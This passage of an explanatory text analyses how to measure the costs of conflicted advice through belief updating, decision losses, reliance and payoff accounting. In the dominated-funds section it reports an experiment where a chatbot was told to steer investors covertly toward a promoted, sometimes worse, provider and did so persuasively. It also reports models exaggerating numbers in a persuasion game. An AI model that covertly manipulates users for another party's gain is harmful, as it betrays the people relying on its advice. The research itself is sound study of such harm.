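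A single pair of answers is not enough to estimate both a and b. The same buyer's answers also fit a = 0 and b = 2, which would mean that the buyer ignored the prior. To estimate a and b separately, an investigator needs many pairs of answers in which the prior and the reliability of the advice vary independently.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that the regression has two interpretations, and even perfect estimates of a and b can't distinguish them. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", meaning how the messages come about.) People may misjudge how informative a message is but apply Bayes' rule correctly, or they may know how informative it is but fail to apply the rule. For example, a buyer who thinks the advisor recommends only one in six bad products will calculate a likelihood ratio of 6 and correctly arrive at 0.8.

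An investigator who wants to distinguish them has to ask about the advisor as well as the product. A simple question is "Out of 100 bad products, how many would this advisor recommend?", with a matching question about good products. For a buyer who knows that the advisor recommends every good product and who ends at 0.8, the gap of 0.23 divides as follows:

| Buyer's estimate of q | Posterior given that estimate | Gap from misjudging the advisor | Gap from misusing the message |
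|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1/6 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0 |

The distinction matters in practice because publishing the advisor's record could correct the belief of the buyer in the last row, but the buyer in the first row would learn nothing new from it. Whether a buyer who thinks q is 1/6 should have known better is a separate question.

Asking people about the advisor may itself make them suspicious. If the question comes before the recommendation, it may change how they respond, and if it comes afterwards, they may choose an answer that justifies their earlier ones. Randomizing the order would at least show whether it matters.

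### When the receiver doesn't know how the messages arise

Most people who receive advice have never seen the advisor's record, so there is no single correct posterior for them. If all a buyer knows is that the advisor recommends every good product, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the posterior could be anything from 1 down to 0.4.

A buyer who can say how likely each value of q is can still use Bayes' rule. For a single recommendation, they should use the average value of q, weighted by how likely they think each value is. A buyer who considers every value equally likely uses 0.5 and arrives at a posterior of 0.571. A buyer who expects most advisors to be honest might use 0.1 and arrive at 0.87. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and it gives no reason to prefer one starting point to the other.

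Kovach and colleagues show that if an investigator places no restriction on what a person thinks about the source of the messages, Bayes' rule can justify a move from any probability to any other, as long as neither is 0 or 1. The only firm prediction is that someone who is completely certain never changes their mind.

The comparison is still useful if the investigator states what the posterior assumes. A posterior based on the advisor's true strategy shows how informative the messages were. To measure how well the receiver reasoned, the investigator can compare their answer with a posterior based on their own estimate of that strategy. If the evidence available to the receiver only narrows q to between 0.3 and 0.9, the posterior lies between 0.43 and 0.69. An answer of 0.8 is then at least 0.11 too high, even though the exact posterior is unknown.

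### An experiment with unexplained AI recommendations

Kovach and colleagues studied how people respond when they know little about where a recommendation comes from. They recruited 377 US residents online and showed each one 160 photographs of faces. Participants gave the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21 when it was taken. An "AI Assistant" then announced either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The AI had no stake in the answer, so this was not conflicted advice, but people who receive conflicted advice face the same problem of interpreting an unexplained message.

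The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups. They told the 189 people in one group nothing about the AI's accuracy. They told the 188 in the other that it was right about 76% of the time, correctly identifying about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. One randomly chosen answer from each participant determined their chance of a $6 bonus under the binarized rule. The researchers told participants that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning the bonus, but withheld the details of the rule until the end.

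After dropping the few rounds in which time ran out, Kovach and colleagues had 60,252 pairs of answers. In 78.6% of them, the participant did not change the first answer at all. Three patterns appeared in the averages:

- Participants who were already nearly certain hardly moved when the AI agreed with them. Those who started at 0.9 or above changed by an average of only 0.008 after "More likely Over 21".
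- Participants who were nearly certain moved a long way when the AI disagreed. Those who started at 0.1 or below went from an average of 0.025 to 0.318 after "More likely Over 21".
- Participants who were unsure but leaned the other way moved by only about 0.08.

Bayes' rule predicts nearly the opposite. The AI answered "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, so that answer had a likelihood ratio of 2.75. It should move a belief of 0.025 to only 0.07, but a belief of 0.45 to 0.69. Participants overreacted when they had been almost certain and underreacted when they had been unsure, so a single value of b cannot describe both responses.

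This calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's. But both looked at the same photograph, and both may misjudge a face that looks old for its age. The recommendation is then weaker evidence than its overall accuracy suggests. The same problem arises when a buyer and an advisor have read the same product review. However, shared errors don't explain why participants responded most strongly when they had seemed most certain.

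Kovach and colleagues compared three accounts of the data. The first is the Grether regression with an added constant, which allows for a general tendency to say "over 21". They estimated a at 0.78 and b at 0.51. In the second, the contraction rule, people average their first answer with a fixed number associated with the recommendation. In the third, weighted inertial updating, someone who hears "More likely Over 21" and started below 0.5 moves part of the way to 0.5, the nearest probability that agrees with the recommendation. Someone already above 0.5 stays where they are.

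The estimates in the paper imply these answers after "More likely Over 21":

| First answer | Bayes' rule | Grether regression | Contraction rule | Inertial updating | Participants' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.48 | about 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | about 0.95 |

The Grether regression captured 42% of the predictable variation in participants' answers, compared with 91% for each of the other two models. Inertial updating reached 91% with one adjustable parameter, while the regression had three. But when Kovach and colleagues fitted the models to each participant separately, the regression did better than a more flexible version of inertial updating for 38% of participants. An investigator should therefore plot second answers against first answers before summarising them with a and b.

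Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they updated. It also hardly changed their estimates of its accuracy, which later averaged 68% in the informed group and 67% in the other group. But participants who thought the AI was more accurate gave its recommendations more weight, which is another reason to ask people how accurate they think the advisor is.

Overall, participants trusted the AI too little. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% with the recommendations, while the AI's accuracy was 76.3%, counting an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 0.5. Some of this caution could be anchoring on their first answers. The response slider had no preset value, to avoid suggesting an answer, but everyone gave a first answer and received advice. Without the control groups described above, we can't tell how many answers stayed the same because participants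 were asked twice.

### Working out a posterior from free text

So far the advisor has had only two possible messages. Real advisors write sentences, so an investigator must decide which sentences count as the same message.

Suppose an advisor describes 200 products, of which 80 are good. A reader sorts the descriptions by how warmly they recommend the product:

| Description | Good products | Bad products | Share that are good |
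|---|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Mild recommendation | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| No recommendation | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The last column gives the posterior for each kind of description, assuming the buyer faces the same mix of products. If the reader had recorded only whether the advisor recommended the product, the posterior would be the familiar 0.571, because 80 of the 140 recommended products are good. A buyer who believed 0.571 after a mild recommendation would then seem to have judged it perfectly, even though their belief is 0.24 too high.

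When the messages are more varied, researchers train a statistical model, called a decoder, to predict the state from the message. They should train it on some messages and test it on others, because a decoder can memorise the messages it was trained on. If the state is a number, the prediction estimates the posterior mean, which is the average true state across messages of that kind.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used this method in an experiment with eight language models, each with the goal of getting the receiver to choose a number that was b above the true one. They used five values of b from 0 to 0.12, with 200 numbers for each combination of model, b and instructions. One version of the basic instructions was neutral, one urged the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed honesty. Further tests brought the total to 39,569 messages.

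To measure how much the messages conveyed, the researchers used a score that is 1 if the decoder can tell which twentieth of the scale the true number falls in, and 0 if the message is useless. The seven models that kept to the required format had these average scores:

| b | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
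| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models got these scores because they tended to output the true number plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their outputs were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or urged the models to maximise their payoff.

The models gained nothing by exaggerating, because the decoder learned to subtract b. The scores therefore measure what someone who knew the advisor's habits could learn, rather than what an actual reader would believe.

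They also depend on the decoder. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tried one that used only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Embeddings do not preserve the value of a figure such as 0.0592, so this decoder treated almost fully informative messages as nearly worthless.

The decoder the researchers had chosen in advance avoided that problem by reading the first number in each message. It failed in a further test, where they told each model how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has. Some models then replied with ranges, as the theory prescribes. The decoder read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, then treated both as points on one scale. At b = 0.01, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stated one of the seven correct ranges in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder detected only two ranges and gave it a score of 0.170.

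The mistake reversed the paper's main conclusion about which models could follow the theory. After the researchers handled each message format separately, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529. They also searched the messages for correct ranges without using a statistical model. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and on b, while the other four models almost never did. Nothing in the original analysis had indicated an error, so the researchers recommend that any study relying on a decoder also include a check that doesn't use one.

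The models can produce the right ranges, but this doesn't prove that they can derive them. When the researchers asked for an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true ones with any frequency, in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly complied, using labels such as "Interval 9". In the earlier test, it may have worked out the ranges or applied a formula from its training data to whatever number it received.

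The models' usual message, the true number plus b, also shows why the direction in which a belief moves is a poor measure of harm. Suppose b is 0.12 and a receiver whose best guess is 0.5 takes the message literally. If the true number is 0.7, the message is 0.82, and the receiver's error falls from 0.2 to 0.12. If the true number is 0.45, the message is 0.57, and the error rises from 0.05 to 0.12. In both cases the receiver's belief rises to where the advisor wants it, 0.12 above what someone who knew the advisor's habit would believe, but only in the second case does it end up further from the truth than it started.

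## Measuring what the receiver's decision cost

To measure the loss from a decision, an investigator needs the receiver's choice and a payoff rule, which gives the receiver's payoff for every combination of choice and state. The buyer's payoff is +10 for buying a good product, −10 for buying a bad one and 0 for declining.

The receiver has to know the scoring rule too. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, point out that people who don't know how a study will score them must guess what counts as a good decision, and their guesses will differ. Suppose researchers pay participants a flat fee, ask them to "choose well" and then score them with the buyer's payoffs. A participant who thinks that missing a good product is worse than buying a bad one may buy when the chance of a good product is only 0.426. The researchers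 would record an error of judgement, although the participant was only pursuing a different goal. Paying people by one rule and evaluating them by another creates the same problem.

The payoffs should also reward people for using the advice. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, recommend calculating before an experiment how much more a perfectly rational participant would earn by using the information than by ignoring it. They did this for an earlier experiment in which people used displays of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. Using the displays perfectly would have raised a participant's pay by only 2% to 7%. The original researchers had reported that, with one display, half of the decisions earned more than 95% of the maximum. But someone who ignored the displays and always left at the best fixed time would have averaged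 between 90% and 96% of the maximum, depending on the scenario. A score close to the maximum may therefore mean only that the decision was easy, so researchers should also report what a participant would earn without the advice.

### Separating luck from error

A good decision can turn out badly. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast and then sees no rain. Taking it was still right if the forecast made rain likely enough.

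Judging a buyer's decision only by its outcome can be misleading. At q = 0.5, the expected payoff from buying a recommended product is 0.571 × 10 − 0.429 × 10 = 1.43, compared with 0 from declining, so buying is the correct choice even if the product turns out to be bad and the buyer loses 10. At q = 0.9, a buyer might still gain 10, but the decision to buy is a mistake because its expected payoff is −1.49.

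Luck averages out over many decisions, but slowly. At q = 0.9, the payoff from buying a recommended product has a standard deviation of 9.9, much larger than the average loss of 1.49. An investigator who scored decisions by their actual payoffs would need about 180 purchases before a loss of that size was two standard errors from zero, while one who scored them by expected payoff would see the loss at the first purchase.

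However, the expected payoff depends on what the investigator believes about the advisor. If they think q is 0.5 when it is 0.9, they will credit the buyer with a gain of 1.43 on purchases that lose 1.49 on average. They will also misjudge a buyer who knows something they don't. Realized payoffs don't depend on these assumptions, so an investigator should record both expected and realized payoffs. If the two still differ over a long record, the investigator has probably misjudged the advisor or overlooked something the buyers knew. A customer seeking compensation also has to show realized losses.

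Neither score includes the cost of checking the advice, which can reverse the result. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies people who can gather more information after hearing from an AI. It shows that advice can lower the expected payoff of the final choice even when they respond optimally, because it changes how much further information is worth gathering. Suppose our buyer can pay 3 for an inspection that reveals a product's quality, and the advisor is fairly reliable, with q = 0.2:

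| | No advice | Advice with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Inspect every product and buy the good ones | Buy what the advisor recommends, without inspecting |
| Average payoff from the purchases | 4 | 2.8 |
| Average cost of inspections | 3 | 0 |
| Net payoff | 1 | 2.8 |

The advice left the buyer 1.8 better off per product, but someone who scored only the purchases would conclude that it left them 1.2 worse off.

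### When a belief error costs nothing

A buyer who thinks a product is good with probability p expects to earn 10p − 10(1 − p) from buying it, so they buy if p is above 0.5. If p and the correct posterior π are on the same side of 0.5, the buyer makes the same decision as a Bayesian and loses nothing. If they are on opposite sides, the buyer's expected loss compared with the Bayesian decision is |20π − 10|, however far p is from π.

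| q | Correct posterior | Buyer's belief | Belief error | Loss per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 1 | 0.429 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 0.49 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 0.51 | 0.084 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.426 | 1 | 0.574 | 1.49 |

In the first row, the buyer is certain that a recommended product is good. This is a large error, but it does no financial harm because a Bayesian would buy the product too. At q = 0.9, an advisor who raises the buyer's belief from 0.426 to 0.49 also does no financial harm, while one who raises it to 0.51 triggers purchases that lose 1.49 each. The advisor recommends 94 of every 100 products, so the loss is 1.4 per product. It would be no larger if the buyer became completely certain. A deceptive message therefore need not do any damage, as Sobel's results also imply.

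The threshold depends on the decision. Wu and colleagues use the example of a car park owner deciding whether to salt before a cold night. Salting needlessly costs 10, and failing to salt before a freeze costs 100, so the owner should salt whenever the chance of a freeze is above about 9%. Suppose the true chance is 5% and a salt merchant persuades the owner that it is 12%. The owner salts, at an expected cost of 9.5 instead of 5. The same exaggeration would cost nothing if the true chance were 20%, because the owner should salt anyway.

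A small belief error can cause only a small loss, although a large one may cause none. Suppose the best and worst payoffs differ by 1. Changing the probability of one of two states from p to π then changes the expected payoff of any action by at most |p − π|. The receiver's chosen action looked at least as good as every alternative at p, so at π it can be worse than the best alternative by at most 2|p − π|. For the buyer, whose payoffs span 20, a belief error of 0.084 can cause a loss of at most 3.4 per recommendation, and the actual loss was 1.49.

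Researchers have studied this link for forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration in a particular decision by the payoff someone loses by trusting the forecasts. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, take the largest such loss across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. According to *Persuasive Calibration* (2025), they showed that this largest loss is at most twice the average calibration error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) states that forecasts are perfectly calibrated only if, whatever the decision, nobody who relied on them could have done better by consistently responding differently to some forecast.

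This suggests why an investigator should measure beliefs even when the decision being studied shows no loss. Suppose the buyer who is certain of every recommendation at q = 0.5 can also pay the seller 1 for a guarantee that repays the loss of 10 if the product is bad. The guarantee is worth 4.29 on average, but this buyer will see no use for it. Their certainty caused no loss when they bought the product, but it now costs them 3.29 on average because they decline the guarantee.

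### Finding where the receiver went wrong

Response loss is the gap between the best-response payoff and what the receiver actually earned. Hullman and colleagues divide the receiver's task into four stages, each with its own loss:

- Prior loss comes from starting with the wrong beliefs.
- Receiver loss comes from misreading the information.
- Updating loss comes from combining the information with the prior incorrectly.
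- Optimization loss comes from choosing an action that doesn't suit one's own beliefs.

Suppose that an experiment tells buyers that 40% of products are good and shows them a chart of the advisor's record, with q = 0.9. Each of these four buyers makes one mistake:

| Stage | Mistake | Belief after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Thinks 60% of products are good | 0.625 |
| Reading | Misreads the chart as showing q = 0.5 | 0.571 |
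| Updating | Knows both figures but lets a recommendation triple the odds | 0.667 |
| Optimization | Buys anything with more than a 40% chance of being good | 0.426 |

All four buy every recommended product and lose 1.4 per product, so the investigator cannot tell from their choices which mistake each one made. The investigator has to ask for their prior, check what they understood from the chart and ask for their belief after the recommendation.

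With those answers, the investigator can calculate how much each stage cost. Let V₀ be the best-response payoff. Let V₁ be what the buyer would earn with their own prior but no further mistakes, V₂ with their own prior and their own reading of the information, and V₃ with their own updating as well. V₄ is what they actually earned. Then

response loss = (V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + (V₂ − V₃) + (V₃ − V₄),

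where the four terms are the prior, receiver, updating and optimization losses in that order.

A term can be negative, because one mistake may offset another. A buyer who thinks 60% of products are good, but won't buy unless a product has at least a 70% chance of being good, declines everything at q = 0.9, which is the right choice. The prior loss is 1.4 and the optimization loss is −1.4. Correcting only the buyer's prior wouldn't help, and correcting only their excessive caution would cost them money.

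Hullman and colleagues add that participants may misunderstand the task, which can produce any of the four losses. They also leave open when researchers can estimate the losses reliably.

The breakdown makes sense only if participants could have worked out the right choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to see how often experiments meet this requirement. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so in only some of their experimental conditions. Seven clearly used the same rule to pay participants and to evaluate them.

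In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book a flight after seeing an AI's prediction of whether it will be late. They learn that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. If the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, a flight it warns about has an 80% chance of being late if half of all flights are late, but only a 31% chance if one in ten is. A participant who follows a wrong warning may therefore have relied on the AI too much or made a sensible guess about how often the airline's flights are late.

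An experiment on conflicted advice also cannot show that buyers used the advice badly if it gives them no way to learn about q. It can still show that the advice lowered their earnings if it randomly assigns who receives advice.

### Estimating losses from choices alone

Wu and colleagues have a way of splitting the loss that doesn't require asking about every stage. It compares the receiver's choices with the states in which they made them. Suppose that someone sees only what the buyer chose, but knows how often each choice went with a good or a bad product. Let C be the most this person could earn by acting on that information. If V is the best-response payoff, N the no-advice payoff and B what the buyer actually earned, then

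belief loss = (V − C) / (V − N)

optimization loss = (C − B) / (V − N).

Belief loss measures how far the buyer's choices failed to reflect differences between the messages. Optimization loss measures how badly the buyer used the differences that the choices do reflect. Here is how four buyers would score at q = 0.5, where V is 1 and N is 0:

| Buyer | B | C | Belief loss | Optimization loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
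| Follows every recommendation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys everything | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Does the opposite of what the advisor recommends | −3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Intends to follow but presses the wrong button one time in five | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The contrarian in the third row clearly understood the messages, since anyone who reversed this buyer's choices would earn the maximum. The last row shows a weakness of the method, which counts the whole loss as belief loss even though this buyer understood every message and only chose wrongly by mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one can infer little about beliefs from a choice between two actions, and suggest offering more actions or asking for beliefs directly.

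The names of the losses can also be misleading. At q = 0.9, a buyer who follows every recommendation has a B of −1.4 and a C of 0, so the loss is 1.4. We have to report it in payoffs because V and N are both 0 and we can't divide by V − N. All of it counts as optimization loss, even if the buyer mistakenly believed q was 0.5 and acted sensibly on that belief. Wu and colleagues include faulty updating in optimization loss, while Hullman and colleagues treat it separately, so we can't compare figures from the two methods without checking the definitions.

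Inferring people's losses from their stated beliefs can overestimate what they actually lost. Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people saw charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores, decided whether to pay for a new player, and estimated the probability that the team would score higher with the player than without. The participants' decisions earned close to the maximum. Acting on their stated probabilities would have earned them considerably less, but recalibrating those probabilities removed most of the shortfall. Participants had evidently understood the charts but had trouble expressing what they knew as that particular probability.

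### Following too often or following the wrong advice

A receiver can lose by following too much advice or by following the wrong pieces of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses by looking at cases where the advisor disagrees with the choice the receiver would have made alone. The receiver's reliance level is the share of those cases in which they follow the advisor.

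Take again the advisor who describes 200 products, with 80 strong recommendations (75% of them for good products) and 60 mild ones (a third of them for good products). A buyer who would otherwise decline everything therefore faces 140 recommendations that conflict with their own choice. Buying a strongly recommended product earns 5 on average, while buying a mildly recommended one loses 3.33. Suppose this buyer follows 110 of the 140:

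| | Strong recommendations followed | Mild recommendations followed | Average payoff per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Best way to follow 110 | 80 | 30 | 1.5 |
| What the buyer did | 65 | 45 | 0.875 |

Let M be the payoff in the middle row, which is the most anyone could earn at the buyer's own reliance level. Then

reliance loss = (V − M) / (V − N)

discrimination loss = (M − B) / (V − N).

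In this framework, N is the payoff from always following the advisor or from never following them, whichever is higher. Here N is 1, the payoff from following every recommendation. The reliance loss is 0.5 and the discrimination loss is 0.625, so more than half of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong recommendations to follow. A buyer who followed the right number of recommendations, 80, could still lose heavily if many of them were mild.

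Measuring both losses in payoffs also prevents the common mistake of assuming that a reliance level far from the ideal must cause a large loss. If the advisor and the buyer are equally poor judges, it hardly matters whom the buyer follows, so the buyer loses almost nothing by relying on the advisor too much or too little.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with suggestions from an AI. The original researchers had found that explaining the suggestions did not improve performance, and thought the explanations might have made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss, most of which came from misjudging which suggestions to accept. The AI had no stake in the answers, but the finding matters for conflicted advice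 too, because if customers lose mainly by failing to tell an advisor's good recommendations from the bad ones, a general warning to be less trusting will not help them much.

The best-response payoff is hard to estimate when every case is different. If a record contains each message only once, a benchmark fitted to that record can treat every outcome as predictable. V is then too high, which makes the receivers look worse than they were. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had set aside.

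### Dominated options

To use any of these methods, a researcher must know what each outcome is worth to the receiver. An experimenter can set the payoffs, but outside the laboratory people have different tastes. A customer who chooses a fund with a low average return may have received bad advice, or may just dislike risk.

A dominated option avoids this problem. One option dominates another if it leaves the receiver better off in every state, so nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose the other. For example, a health plan that lowers the deductible by $500 but costs $600 more a year is the worse deal for the healthy and the sick alike, provided that the plans are otherwise identical. (The deductible is what patients pay themselves before the insurer contributes.)

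Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor studied 23,897 employees of a US firm whose health plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible left employees worse off financially, however much care they needed, than an otherwise identical plan with a higher one. Most employees chose one of these dominated plans, and their excess spending equalled 24% of their premiums. The study shows that people make such mistakes with large sums at stake, and that researchers can calculate the cost without knowing anyone's attitude to risk, but it did not test the effect of advice.

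The method works only if the options are the same in every other way that matters to the receiver, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than in a market. It also misses most bad advice. An advisor who sells a risky fund to a cautious retiree may do great harm, but the fund is not dominated if it pays more in good years.

### An experiment with dominated funds

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a dominated option to measure the effect of conflicted advice from a chatbot. Each investor in their online experiment received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors first chose a fixed amount x, between 15 and 100, to put into an index fund each period. The rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period, the index rose by 30% with probability 0.7 or fell by 10% with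 probability 0.3.

Investors then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A deducted 2 units from each payment into the fund and 9% of the final value. Provider B deducted 6 units and 3%. The final value is

(x − fee per payment) × (1 − percentage fee) × G,

where G depends only on how the index moves. G is the same for both providers, so whichever is better for a given x is better whatever happens to the index. A is better if 0.91(x − 2) is greater than 0.97(x − 6), which is true when x is below 66.7. Investors learned the exact fees only after fixing x, so the advice could affect only their choice of provider.

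The experiment ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 were investors:

- 300 investors received no advice.
- 600 talked with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, presented as a neutral AI advisor.
- 600 talked with the same chatbot, presented as their bank's. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider.
- 600 talked with another participant, who received £2.50 on the same condition.
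- 200 talked with a participant who reported working as a financial advisor, also for £2.50. The researchers treated this small group as exploratory.

A random draw decided which provider each advisor promoted. The researchers told the chatbot to steer undecided investors subtly towards that provider and never to mention doing so. When they instead asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice did not come from an inability to compare the fees.

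Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. With advice, the percentages were as follows:

| Advisor | Promoted the better provider | Promoted the worse provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| Paid lay advisor | 80.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |
| Paid professional | 82.2 | 38.4 | 43.8 |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The share averaged 60.8% over the two cases, slightly below the share without advice. The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than lay advisors in both cases, by 9.9 and 13.6 points. Professional advisors came closer to the chatbots, and when promoting the worse provider they were not significantly less persuasive than the two chatbots combined.

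The last column is the most reliable evidence, because it compares investors whom the researchers assigned at random within the same group. The groups took part on different days and differed somewhat: 38% of the investors without advice came from Africa, compared with 16% of those with lay advisors. Adjusting for such differences changed the main estimates by at most about 3 points.

Presenting the chatbot as the bank's made no detectable difference. When it promoted the worse provider, investors chose correctly only 0.8 points more often than with the neutral chatbot. The standard error was 4 points, so the bank label could have protected investors by up to about 9 points, which is still too little to cancel most of the harm. Investors knew from the disclosure that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large the bonus was or which provider triggered it. A more specific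 notice, such as "We earn £2.50 if you choose Provider A", might have worked better.

Bad advice also had less effect on investors who would have made the same mistake without it. Those who had invested 67 or more, for whom B was better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice and 48.4% of the time when the neutral chatbot promoted A. Those who had invested less, for whom A was better, chose correctly 28.1% of the time without advice, perhaps because B's lower percentage fee attracted them. Promoting B to them reduced this to 15.8%.

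Greubel and colleagues report the share of investors who chose the worse provider but not what the mistake cost. We can calculate the expected cost from the fees. The index grows by an average of 0.7 × 30% − 0.3 × 10% = 18% per period, so the expected value of G is 1.18 + 1.18² + … + 1.18⁶ = 11.14. Choosing the worse provider therefore costs 11.14 × |0.06x − 4| units on average:

| Amount invested per period | Better provider | Expected cost of choosing the other | Share of the fund's value lost |
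|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A | 34.5 units (8.6p) | 26% |
| 50 | A | 11.1 units (2.8p) | 2.3% |
| 66 | A | 0.4 units (0.1p) | 0.1% |
| 80 | B | 8.9 units (2.2p) | 1.1% |
| 100 | B | 22.3 units (5.6p) | 2.2% |

The realized cost depends on the index. For someone investing 100 units, it ranges from 8 if the index falls in every period to 33 if it always rises, so the worse provider leaves the investor with less whatever the index does.

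Counting wrong choices gives the same weight to a mistake that costs a tenth of a penny as to one that costs nearly 80 times as much. No mistake in the experiment cost more than 9 pence on average, while participants earned an average of £4.46. Among investors for whom B was better, the neutral chatbot's promotion of A reduced correct choices by 39 percentage points. Each mistake cost these investors at most 5.6 pence, so the promotion cost them at most about 2 pence each on average. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's choices, but it does not show that they would be as easy to steer with their savings at stake. Investors chose correctly more often when the providers differed more.

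The experiment also didn't measure most of what we would want to know about investors' beliefs. Investors said afterwards how confident they were that they had chosen the better provider, but they didn't give a probability before and after the advice, so we can't tell whether those who followed bad advice were convinced by it or had been close to indifferent. Their satisfaction is not much of a guide either. On a five-point scale, their average rating of the neutral chatbot's advice was 4.08 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

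## Measuring what the advisor and others gained

The advisor's gain can be much larger or much smaller than the receiver's loss. In the bank-chatbot experiment, the participant playing the bank could earn £2.50 from a mistake that cost the investor at most 9 pence on average. The researchers supplied the £2.50, so almost none of it came from the investor. In the product example, the commission is much smaller than the buyer's loss.

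### Drawing up the account

An investigator can find out where a loss went by listing everyone whose payoff the advice may have changed and comparing each payoff in the same two situations. The list usually includes the receiver, the advisor, the seller or employer who pays the advisor (the advisor's principal), and other people who receive advice or trade in the same market.

If a buyer follows every recommendation, an honest advisor sells 40 out of 100 products and a conflicted advisor with q = 0.9 sells 94. The 54 extra sales are all of bad products. With the conflicted advisor, the buyer's average payoff per product falls from 4 to −1.4, a loss of 5.4, while the advisor's average income per product rises from 0.80 to 1.88, a gain of 1.08.

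The other 4.32 either went to the seller or was wasted, and we need the seller's costs to know which. Suppose the price is 10, so a good product is worth 20 to the buyer and a bad one nothing. After paying the commission, the seller keeps 8 from each sale, minus the cost of making the product. If the product is a download that costs nothing to supply, the seller gains the whole 4.32. If it costs 8 to make, the seller gains nothing, and the 4.32 is labour and materials that went into things of no use to anyone. With a cost of 3, the account looks like this:

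| Average payoff per product | Honest advisor | Advisor with q = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 4.00 | −1.40 | −5.40 |
| Advisor | 0.80 | 1.88 | +1.08 |
| Seller | 2.00 | 4.70 | +2.70 |
| Total | 6.80 | 5.18 | −1.62 |

The transfer is 1.08 + 2.70 = 3.78, and the remaining 1.62 is waste. An investigator who knew only the commission would find less than a third of the transfer.

The account must measure every gain and loss against the same alternative. If the alternative is no advice, the buyer loses 1.40, the advisor gains 1.88 and the seller gains 4.70. The gains are much larger than the loss because nobody would have bought the 40 good products without advice, and those sales create value. The account won't balance if it measures the buyer's loss against honest advice and the advisor's gain against no advice.

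Other recipients of the advice can gain too. If competition forces the seller to spend its extra profit on lower prices, wary buyers who turn down bad products pay less because trusting buyers accept them. The seller's accounts would then show no gain, even though trusting buyers are subsidizing wary ones.

### When the advisor's gain is a poor measure of harm

The size of a commission depends on what it takes to persuade the advisor, which may have little to do with how much the buyer loses from the advice. If the advisor at q = 0.9 earned 0.02 per sale instead of 2, the buyer would still lose 5.4 per product, and the advisor would gain about 0.01.

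An advisor can also gain without giving anyone worse advice. Suppose two funds are identical, including their fees, but only one pays a commission. By always recommending that fund, an advisor earns more and the customer loses nothing. The extra income comes from the fund company, which may have taken the business from its rival.

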